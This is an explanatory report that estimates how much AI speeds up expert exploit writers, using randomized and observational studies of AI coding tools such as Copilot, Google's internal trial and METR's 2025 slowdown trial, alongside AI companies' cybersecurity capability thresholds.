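# What trials of AI coding tools imply about how much AI speeds up expert hackers

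## What expert hacking uplift means and why developer trials are used to estimate it

In research on AI risk, "uplift" means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. They might finish faster, succeed more often or produce more. Expert uplift is the gain for people who could already do the task well on their own. In hacking, these are the professionals who find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. Some work for software companies that want to fix the weaknesses, some are hired to test clients' networks by breaking into them, and some are criminals or work for intelligence agencies. AI's effect on their speed matters for both defence and attack, but researchers have measured it far less than AI's effect on ordinary software developers. People who want a figure for expert hackers therefore often use one measured on developers.

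A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something it should not, such as reveal another user's files. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, because developing one takes further work. Practitioners call a vulnerability a zero-day when the software's maker does not yet know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

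### The work of writing an exploit

A specialist begins by learning what the target does, where it takes in outside data, and what its programmers assumed. If the source code isn't available, the specialist has to work out what the program does from the finished product, which is called reverse engineering. The specialist then looks for a flaw, meaning a place where the programmers' assumptions fail, and checks that the misbehaviour really happens and that an outsider could cause it. This check rules out many suspected flaws.

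The specialist then writes the exploit, which turns a misbehaviour (perhaps no more than a crash) into a desired effect. Next, the specialist has to make the exploit reliable. One that works only occasionally on its author's own machine is of little use, and making it work nearly every time on computers with other software versions and settings can take a large part of the effort. In practice, the specialist goes back to searching whenever a promising flaw turns out to be useless.

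### Better than what?

Any claim about uplift needs a baseline, and sources choose different ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks that compares attackers who use AI with attackers who use next to none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses the tools that existed in 2021 as its baseline for biological weapons. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An expert who has used AI daily for two years may gain little from a new model compared with last month's tools, but a great deal compared with those of 2021.

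Earlier studies of generative AI at work tend to find that less experienced workers gain the most, so a figure for beginners could badly overstate how much the same tool helps experienced ones. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites this pattern as its reason for studying highly skilled developers.

### How a randomized trial isolates the effect of AI

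A randomized trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are similar on average in everything except the AI, including skill and motivation, so the difference between their results is an estimate of the AI's effect. Without random assignment, hackers who use AI might be younger, more curious, or drawn to easier targets than those who don't, and any of these could explain a difference in speed. In a small trial, luck alone can produce a gap, so researchers publish a range of plausible effects alongside the single figure.

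The simplest trial design randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. Researchers need this design when everyone does the same exercise, because someone who has already written a program can't write it again as a new task. But programmers differ a lot, and those differences can hide the effect of AI unless the trial has many participants. The need for many participants is a serious obstacle when studying a small profession.

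Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomized tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks waiting to be done in software projects they knew well. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks. Comparing each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it removed nearly all of the variation between fast and slow workers. Sixteen developers would have been too few to give a usable answer if the trial had randomized people.

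The design has its own drawbacks. A developer may pick up an idea on an AI task and use it on the next one. Since the tasks are listed before the coin flip, the trial leaves out work that someone would attempt only with AI's help, which might be the larger part of the gain for hackers. The coin flip also decided only whether developers were allowed to use AI, and they could leave it off when they thought it wouldn't help, so the trial measures the effect of having AI available.

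Fixing the jobs in advance avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which, as Becker and colleagues point out, counted lines of code or the number of changes developers submitted. A developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three, which raises the count although no more work gets done. A security team that measured itself by the number of flaws it reported would have the same problem.

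### Putting results on one scale

Becker and colleagues express their result as a time change: the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A value of −50% means that the work takes half as long, and +100% means that it takes twice as long. They call negative values "speedup" and admit that this is "a mild abuse of language", because speed is a rate and their number is a change in time. The speed factor avoids the ambiguity. It is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so anything above 1 means faster with AI. If S is the time change, written as a decimal, then

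speed factor = 1 / (1 + S)

In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% more time when they could use AI, though they had forecast that they would take 24% less. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a very basic web server in 56% less time with AI.

| Result | Time change | Speed factor | Ten hours of work becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% more time, measured by Becker and colleagues | +19% | 0.84 | 11.9 hours |
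| 24% less time, forecast by the same developers | −24% | 1.32 | 7.6 hours |
| 56% less time, measured by Peng and colleagues | −56% | 2.3 | 4.4 hours |

Confusing the percentage of time saved with the percentage increase in speed causes large errors when the effect is large. If a tool cuts the time a task takes by 56% and this is reported as "a 56% speedup", a reader who takes that to mean working 1.56 times as fast will think the tool saved only 36% of the time.

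Converting a study's output counts to a speed factor requires assuming that developers worked the same hours and that their tasks did not get smaller. Under that assumption, developers who finish 26% more tasks in a week have a speed factor of 1.26. Success rates need a different conversion, which matters for exploit writing because a search for a flaw can find nothing. Suppose a specialist spends time T on each attempt and a share p of attempts succeed. One working exploit then takes T/p on average. An AI tool that raises p from 0.2 to 0.3 without changing T cuts that time by a third, which is a speed factor of 1.5.

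Speeding up one stage of a hacking project has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose, as a made-up example, that writing the exploit itself takes 30% of the project's time and AI doubles the speed of that stage alone. The project would take 85% of its former time, a speed factor of about 1.18. Even if AI made the writing instantaneous, the factor would be only 1.43.

### Who needs the figure

Murray and colleagues describe the risk from cyberattacks with four quantities: how many attackers there are, how many attacks each one launches in a year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. They use "volume uplift" for AI letting attackers launch more attacks, "efficacy uplift" for AI making an attack more likely to succeed, and "target uplift" for AI letting attackers take on bigger or better-defended victims. Speeding up an expert most directly increases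 volume, if the expert spends the saved hours on more attacks.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate these quantities for one scenario. The experts' answers varied far more for counts, such as the number of attacks, than for probabilities of success. Measurement would help most where the experts disagree most, and measured speed factors bear on one of those counts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Across their nine scenarios, they also found that AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more, so assuming that AI mainly helps amateurs would be a poor substitute for an estimate.

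They name four groups who could use such figures. Defenders could decide which protections to build first, and people who design tests for AI models could see where a new test would reduce uncertainty the most. AI companies could judge whether to release a model, and regulators could set limits in terms of expected harm. AI companies already have some obligation here. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises them to look for the bottlenecks in offensive operations where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework showing how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

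### What the developers' thresholds cover

AI companies tie their strictest precautions to capability thresholds, and OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it could do by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model.

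A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many important, well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

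Neither definition mentions how much faster a skilled person becomes. OpenAI's biology thresholds, by contrast, refer to the people a model would help: "novice" actors at the High level and "an expert" at the Critical level. Anthropic likewise defines one of its biological thresholds by whether a model can substitute for scarce human specialists. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might "massively boost humans" in cyber work before it automates anything, and that the High level could miss this. The objection has force, although OpenAI's wording is that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating, which leaves some room for other routes. A later OpenAI post on cyber resilience described High as also covering models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is effectively uplift. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)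 also frames cyber risk around models that assist in preparing or carrying out an attack.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its forthcoming model Astra might meet its Critical threshold. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version for vetted security customers, according to CNA's news report of 5 November, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The wording of the thresholds may change, since OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

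OpenAI's evidence for the rating concerned what Astra could do, and OpenAI did not report how long specialists take with and without it. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which starts from known vulnerabilities and so doesn't test the search for a flaw. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. If a model could do the whole job, the expert would only have to give instructions and check results. That would be a very large uplift, but it would still have to be measured. Most experts also work with something weaker, because OpenAI has at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

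### The inference from developers to hackers

Someone who wants a speed factor for expert exploit writers, and finds little direct evidence, can reason like this:

1. Exploit writing is largely programming.
2. Randomized trials show what AI does to the speed of expert programmers.
3. Therefore those trials show what AI does to the speed of expert exploit writers.

The claim that exploit writing is largely programming is quite plausible, since much of both jobs is reading unfamiliar code, building a small program and debugging it until it works. Searching for a flaw is the part least like ordinary development, because a developer usually starts from a description of what needs changing, while an exploit writer may not know whether there is a flaw to find.

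The claim about expert programmers depends on which trial one picks. The speed factor of 2.3 comes from a small assigned exercise that resembles much of the text AI models train on. The factor of 0.84 comes from veterans working on their own large projects with the tools of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Even a reader who accepts both premises must also assume that AI's effect on one kind of programming carries over to another. These two results count against that assumption, because AI made one group of programmers more than twice as fast and the other slower.

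## Experiments with Copilot and similar tools, on set exercises and inside companies

The speed factor of 2.3 comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. The experiment ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub and a third for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The team hired 95 freelance programmers through the marketplace Upwork and gave a random 45 of them Copilot. Most of the participants lived in India or Pakistan, and they averaged six years of coding experience.

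### Set exercises

All participants wrote the same small web server in JavaScript. The program only had to read a page request, supplied as text, and return the correct response, without handling real network traffic. Participants started from skeleton code and had twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not change. Their time was measured from when they received the files until they submitted a program that passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

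Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. So the trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this exercise but poor evidence of how much. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it dropped out, so the finishers in the two groups may have differed in skill despite the random assignment.

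In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google (2024) adapted the Copilot exercise to be closer to daily work there, so they could estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at a large company. They recruited 96 full-time engineers in June and July 2024, and half of them used three AI features built into Google's code editor. These completed code as the engineer typed, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and turned written instructions into edits.

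The engineers received an unfamiliar, partly finished code change of 474 lines across ten files. They had to extend it so that a fictional product would record its messages in Google's storage system, and they were done when all the tests passed. The researchers measured the time each engineer spent in the editor and related tools.

Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and those without it averaged 114, so the AI group took 16% less time. Paradis and colleagues then analyzed the logarithms of the times, which keeps a few very slow sessions from dominating the result. They estimated 26% less time after adjusting for how well participants knew the programming language and this kind of task. When they adjusted instead for seniority, daily coding hours and habitual use of AI, they got 21%, the figure they prefer. The choice of adjustments matters because the AI group happened to include more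 of the heavy coders, who were faster anyway. The interval around the 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial can't quite exclude a small slowdown.

Both results are dated, because the tools of 2022 and 2024 mostly filled in or rewrote code that a person was already working on, whereas current agents can write and test whole changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than the 56%. METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown.

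### An unfamiliar library

In a more recent randomized trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers two tasks that required learning Trio, a Python library (ready-made code that other programs build on). InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers with at least a year of weekly Python use, and that none of them knew Trio. According to the software blog Engineer's Codex, the AI was a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

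The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25. With so few people, that gap could easily be luck (p = 0.39, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 39% of the time). A quiz after the tasks showed a clearer difference. Anthropic, the researchers' employer, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging.

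Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Those who had it do all the coding were somewhat faster but scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose their own way of working. People who were less interested in learning Trio may have been more likely to delegate, which could account for part of the gap in scores.

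Exploit writers often work on unfamiliar software too. If they let an AI do the reading and understand the software less well as a result, they may start faster but could lose time later. The trial is only weak evidence of this, since it tested junior engineers using an old chat assistant on a documented public library. An experienced specialist may know what to delegate and what to read themselves.

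### Why set exercises favour AI

To compare people on the same exercise, researchers need one that is short, comes with complete instructions and has an agreed finishing point. Such exercises also suit an AI model. The instructions for the web server fit on one screen and listed which error code to return in each case, and participants could tell from the tests when to stop. GitHub had trained Copilot on a lot of public code, which probably included many small web servers.

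Across the three exercises, the time saved shrank as the task moved away from common public code, from 56% for the web server to 21% for the change to Google's internal system and about 8%, possibly nothing, for the little-known library. We would expect this if the tools save more time on code that is closer to their training data. But the trials also differed in their participants and tools, so we can't tell how much of the decline is due to the exercises. Paradis and colleagues think their figure is smaller mainly because Upwork freelancers vary more in experience than Google engineers.

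The nearest equivalent in security is reproducing an already documented flaw. The specialist knows that the flaw exists and roughly where it is, and may be able to compare the software maker's fix with the old version. For a famous flaw, the model's training data may contain explanations and sample exploits. Success is also easy to check. The Google exercise is like reproducing a documented flaw in a large, unfamiliar product, where learning how the code is organized takes much of the time.

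Neither experiment involved security work, so this is an analogy. If it holds, a large gain on set exercises suggests a large gain in attacks on computers whose owners haven't installed an available fix. Defenders testing whether such a fix works would benefit too. The exercises are much weaker evidence about the search for unknown flaws, where there may be nothing to find.

### Field experiments inside three companies

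Companies can study AI's effect on ordinary work, rather than on artificial exercises, by giving it to only some of their developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed three randomized experiments of this kind, covering 4,867 developers, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025). Microsoft began the first in September 2022. Accenture, a consulting firm, ran a much smaller one in Southeast Asia from July 2023. The third was at an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which randomized when each team got access during a rollout of about six weeks. All three tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which could do little more than complete code.

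The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of changes a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the project. Combining the three experiments, Cui and colleagues estimated that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including the very noisy data from that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

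The 26% applies to developers who used Copilot, and many who were offered it didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft and Accenture who were offered the tool, whether or not they used it, made only 4.7% more pull requests than those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance.

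Researchers estimate the effect of using Copilot by dividing the effect of offering it by the share of people whom the offer persuaded to use it. If an offer raises a group's average output by 5% and persuades a quarter of the group to use the tool, the estimated gain per user is 20%. This assumes that the offer did not affect the output of people who ignored it. The estimate applies to people who took up Copilot because of the offer, and a veteran who would have refused it may have gained more or less.

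| Randomized experiment | People and work | Result with AI | Speed factor (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, small web server | 56% less time | 2.3 (1.3 to 9.1) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, unfamiliar change | 21% less time | 1.27 (0.97 to 1.67) |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior engineers, new library | 8% less time | 1.09 (could be chance) |
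| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers, their own jobs | 26% more pull requests | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.46) |

The last speed factor again assumes that hours and task sizes didn't change. Both ranges are wide, so the near-perfect match between the results for Google's engineers and for the developers in the company experiments is partly luck.

### Did senior developers gain less?

At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 40% for developers in junior posts and by 7% for those in senior posts. When they split developers by time at the company, the increase was 39% for newer staff and 13% for longer-serving staff. These gaps are large, but the data are so noisy that chance could explain them (p = 0.13 and p = 0.21). Longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which lowers their average. Seniority is an imperfect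 measure of expert programming skill, since some senior staff write little code.

Other studies point the other way or show no difference. Paradis and colleagues found a slight tendency for senior engineers to gain more from AI, but it was far from statistically significant. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of over 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 programmers, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The study was observational, so the experienced programmers who chose AI may differ from those who didn't.

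The developer data don't settle whether AI helps less skilled programmers more than skilled ones (skill levelling), let alone whether it does so among hackers. It would therefore be a mistake to lower the 26% figure for expert hackers because of the Microsoft split.

### Coding agents in 2026

Two studies from 2026 cover both older tools and agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. Their data are far more recent than those of the Copilot experiments, but neither study is randomized, so it is harder to separate the tools' effects from other changes that happened at the same time.

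*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged into the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, mainly Claude Code and, earlier, Cursor. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

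Some of that increase may not be due to AI, because the company was changing in other ways and the developers who took up AI early were already unusually productive. He and colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared that with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. This combines a jump of about 12% when developers first used AI with a larger gain that grew as they used it more.

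Busy developers also use more AI, so He and colleagues trust the direction of the second part more than its size. Their estimates of the average step increase in output after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower estimates wasn't statistically significant. They think the methods that gave lower estimates understate a gain that grows over time.

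The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers but larger in newer projects. Using AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. The 12% may still be the more relevant figure for an exploit writer whose target is a large, old program.

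Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Developers might adopt AI just as they begin a big project, which would make the tool look better than it is, so the researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also compared their estimate for code completion with the randomized result of Cui and colleagues, though Demirer and Musolff worked on both studies.

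Code completion raised the number of commits, the small saved steps in which programmers record their work, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. Further along the route to a finished product, the increase got much smaller:

| Output per developer, all three kinds of tool | Times the level without AI |
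|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

The 2.8 for commits is higher than the speed factor for the small web server, but it counts saved changes to code, not the time taken to finish a piece of work. The 1.3 for releases is a better candidate for a speed factor, though neither figure measures quality. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of newly launched ones. They note that their data miss software that companies build for internal use, and that the effect sizes may differ in other fields.

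### When output counts rise faster than finished work

METR's researchers had criticised output counts because a developer can split one change into several. He and colleagues looked for this at their company and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But they couldn't measure how much the extra code achieved. Developers may also have shifted toward work that AI had made quicker (task substitution), and pull requests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand are worth less than ones the company needed.

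As code output rose at the company in the study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received written comments from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, although that measure misses many kinds of defect.

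Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the material from the previous stage with human effort. How much of one can stand in for the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. That is low. If both inputs count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output Y of a stage is

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

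where X is the incoming material and H is human effort, each set to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI triples X while people work as before, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of X brings Y to no more than 1.26, because someone still has to do the human part.

Like pull requests, suspected flaws in security work are intermediate products that need checking, and AI can produce many more of both. But the company in He and colleagues' study accepted at least 85% of its pull requests into the product, while most suspected flaws never become working exploits. The number of suspected flaws is therefore an even worse guide to finished work than the number of pull requests.

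An example with invented numbers shows how much the speedup in finding suspected flaws can differ from the speedup in producing exploits. Suppose a specialist needs two hours to find a suspected flaw and three hours to check it, one in 20 is usable, and turning a usable one into an exploit takes 60 hours. One exploit then takes 20 × 5 + 60 = 160 hours. If AI halves the time needed to find each suspected flaw, the specialist finds twice as many per hour of searching, but an exploit still takes 140 hours, so the specialist produces exploits only 1.14 times as fast. If the flaws the AI suggests are also worse, so that only one in 30 is usable, an exploit takes 180 hours, longer than without AI.

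Checking might be easier to automate in exploit writing than in ordinary development, because running the target program can often show whether a suspected flaw causes a crash, while a code reviewer has to judge whether a change is correct and worth having. If an agent also ran those tests and cut checking from three hours to half an hour, the specialist in the example would need 30 × 1.5 + 60 = 105 hours even with the worse suspects. That is a speed factor of about 1.5, and more than half of the 105 hours would go into writing the exploit.

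## METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked slower with AI

METR's trial, run between February and June 2025, measured how long developers took on individual tasks, which counts of pull requests and releases don't measure. The developers had planned to do these tasks anyway, in code they knew well, so the trial comes closer than the Copilot experiments to testing how AI affects experts. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

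### The developers and their projects

METR looked for active contributors to popular open-source projects through its own contacts, programming forums and GitHub profiles. Of the 51 developers who filled in a first survey, about 20 had a long enough record on their project and could take part, and 16 supplied the work that Becker and colleagues analysed. METR stopped collecting work from three others, two because their projects had paused development and one for widespread cheating.

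The 16 developers typically had more than ten years' experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. Reviewers generally held new code to a high standard. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

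### What happened to each task

Developers listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs waiting in their projects. METR asked them to split anything that would take more than about two hours, and the tasks averaged two hours each. One developer wanted to fix a function that divides text into sentences, because it treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

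The developers wrote down the tasks and forecasts before the coin flips, so the flips could not influence either. They assigned 136 tasks to the AI group and 110 to the group without AI, an imbalance that chance can explain.

On tasks with AI, developers could use any tool they liked. METR gave most of them a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat assistant and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. It also held a half-hour call with each developer to introduce the tools and made sure they could use the agent on their own project. The developers mostly chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best available when the trial began. On tasks without AI, they had to turn off even AI code completion but could still use ordinary search engines.

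Developers submitted each finished task as a pull request, which another contributor usually reviewed, and then made the changes the reviewer wanted. The time for a task included the work before submission and after review, but not the wait for the reviewer. Developers therefore couldn't look fast by submitting AI-written code that needed a lot of repair. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so for those Becker and colleagues used the average repair time for tasks in the same group.

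### Why the result is 19% when the raw averages give 34%

On raw average times, tasks took 34% longer with AI. This slightly overstates the slowdown, because random assignment happened to put harder tasks in the AI group. The developers forecast that, without AI, tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes on average and those in the other group 106 minutes. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28).

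Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome depends on several things at once:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The numbers α and δ describe how actual times relate to forecasts. That leaves β as the difference AI makes between two tasks with the same forecast. Adding β to a logarithm means multiplying the time itself by e^β, so the time change is

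S = e^β − 1

A β of about 0.174 gives 1.19, or 19% more time. Most of the drop from 1.34 to 1.19 seems to come from adjusting for difficulty, since the tasks in the AI group looked about 9% harder and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives about 1.23. The rest probably comes from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks.

The forecasts were informative, as the method requires. For tasks done without AI, forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The forecasts also capture most of the difference between fast and slow developers, so adding a separate adjustment for each person changed little.

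The conversion from β to S also assumes that AI doesn't change how widely the unexplained part of task times varies. If AI had no effect on ordinary tasks but made a few take much longer, average time would rise by more than the formula gives. Becker and colleagues found no sign of a serious problem in their checks, and other versions of the calculation also showed a slowdown.

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown as +2% to +39%, which corresponds to a speed factor between 0.98 and 0.72, so the slowdown could have been trivial or severe. The interval applies only to these 16 developers and mainly reflects luck in which of their tasks got AI. When Becker and colleagues also allowed for luck in the choice of developers, the interval became somewhat wider. Since the original interval starts at only +2%, it wouldn't have to widen much to include no effect.

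### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens as they worked. METR had people watch 143 hours of the video, 29% of the time the developers spent, and label what was happening at a resolution of about ten seconds. After dropping recordings that were broken, involved cheating or differed from the developer's reported time by more than 20%, METR had 74 left.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading, and searching for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers (about 4% of the time on tasks with AI), and reviewed and cleaned up the output (about 9%). They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

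The time developers spent waiting for AI and reviewing its output nearly accounts for the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, waiting and reviewing take about 15 of the 119 minutes, leaving 104. The developers seem to have spent whatever time AI saved them in writing and reading code on prompting, idling and other work around it. The calculation is crude because the labellers began with the shorter recordings, and longer tasks may have gone differently.

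### Five likely causes

The developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so in principle the trial should have found no slowdown. The simplest explanation is that they didn't notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%, so they would have kept using it even where it slowed them down.

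Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely, including this over-optimism. They used surveys, interviews, the recordings and comparisons between subsets of the tasks. They describe the evidence as suggestive, because splitting 246 tasks leaves groups too small for firm conclusions.

Another likely cause of the slowdown is how well the developers knew their projects. Before each task in the later part of the trial, developers rated their experience with that kind of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on those they could do from memory. One developer, new to a feature that runs checks automatically when code is saved to the project, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of a project, saw no way for the agent to do better than he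 could. Experts working on projects they know well have less to gain from AI because they already spend little time looking things up.

The size and age of the projects also made the work harder for the AI. Developers described agents that edited unrelated parts of a file, and one found that the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large reorganization of the code. The slowdown fits the company study by He and colleagues, which found a small and possibly zero gain in older projects, although that company's developers had newer tools.

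Another factor was the AI's low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then discarded everything and wrote the solution himself.

Developers spend time on each AI suggestion whether or not they keep it, so AI speeds them up only if enough of the suggestions are good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing a request, waiting for the answer and checking it takes four minutes, and that a good answer saves eight minutes after cleanup. The developer breaks even if half the answers are good. If 44% are good, the developer loses about half a minute per request on average, and if 60% are good, the developer saves almost a minute. A modest improvement in reliability could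 therefore turn a slowdown into a speedup, which is one reason to be careful about applying the 2025 result to newer models.

The last of the five is the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project. A maintainer may know that a strange-looking line has to stay because some users still depend on an old data format. The AI can't learn this from the code, and explaining it in a prompt takes time. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change.

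Several of these causes have counterparts in exploit writing, though a specialist attacking someone else's software rarely knows it as well as the maintainers knew their own.

### Explanations that Becker and colleagues could reject

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown, most of which would have attributed it to how they ran the trial. The estimates varied, but none of the checks showed a speedup.

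| Possible problem | Check | Time change |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | Regression on all tasks | +19% |
| Developers misreported their time | Length of the screen recordings used instead | +25%, against +24% for reported time on the same tasks |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Developers left some assigned tasks unfinished, perhaps the hard ones without AI | Only developers who left no tasks unfinished, with or without AI | +21% |
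| Repair times for unreviewed tasks were wrong | One group given an extra hour per unreviewed task and the other none | +14% and +23% |
| An early batch of 25 tasks used a different randomization method | Those tasks left out | +20% |

Cheating doesn't explain the slowdown either. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, labellers found three in which the developer used it, at least one apparently by accident. Where AI was allowed, developers used it in about 84% of the recorded tasks.

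The slowdown is also unlikely to have come from using models that were weak for the time. Most of the recorded tasks with AI involved one of the two Claude models, and the developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before stronger models such as Claude 4 Opus came out.

Ten other possible explanations for the slowdown remain open. Developers may have used AI more than they normally would because they knew METR was studying it, and some said they did. AI may also have led them to do more than the tasks required. When AI was available, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and developers who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

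Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they benefited from it. If AI makes a difficult job less tiring, a person might work on it for more hours a week, and a trial that times single tasks would not measure that gain.

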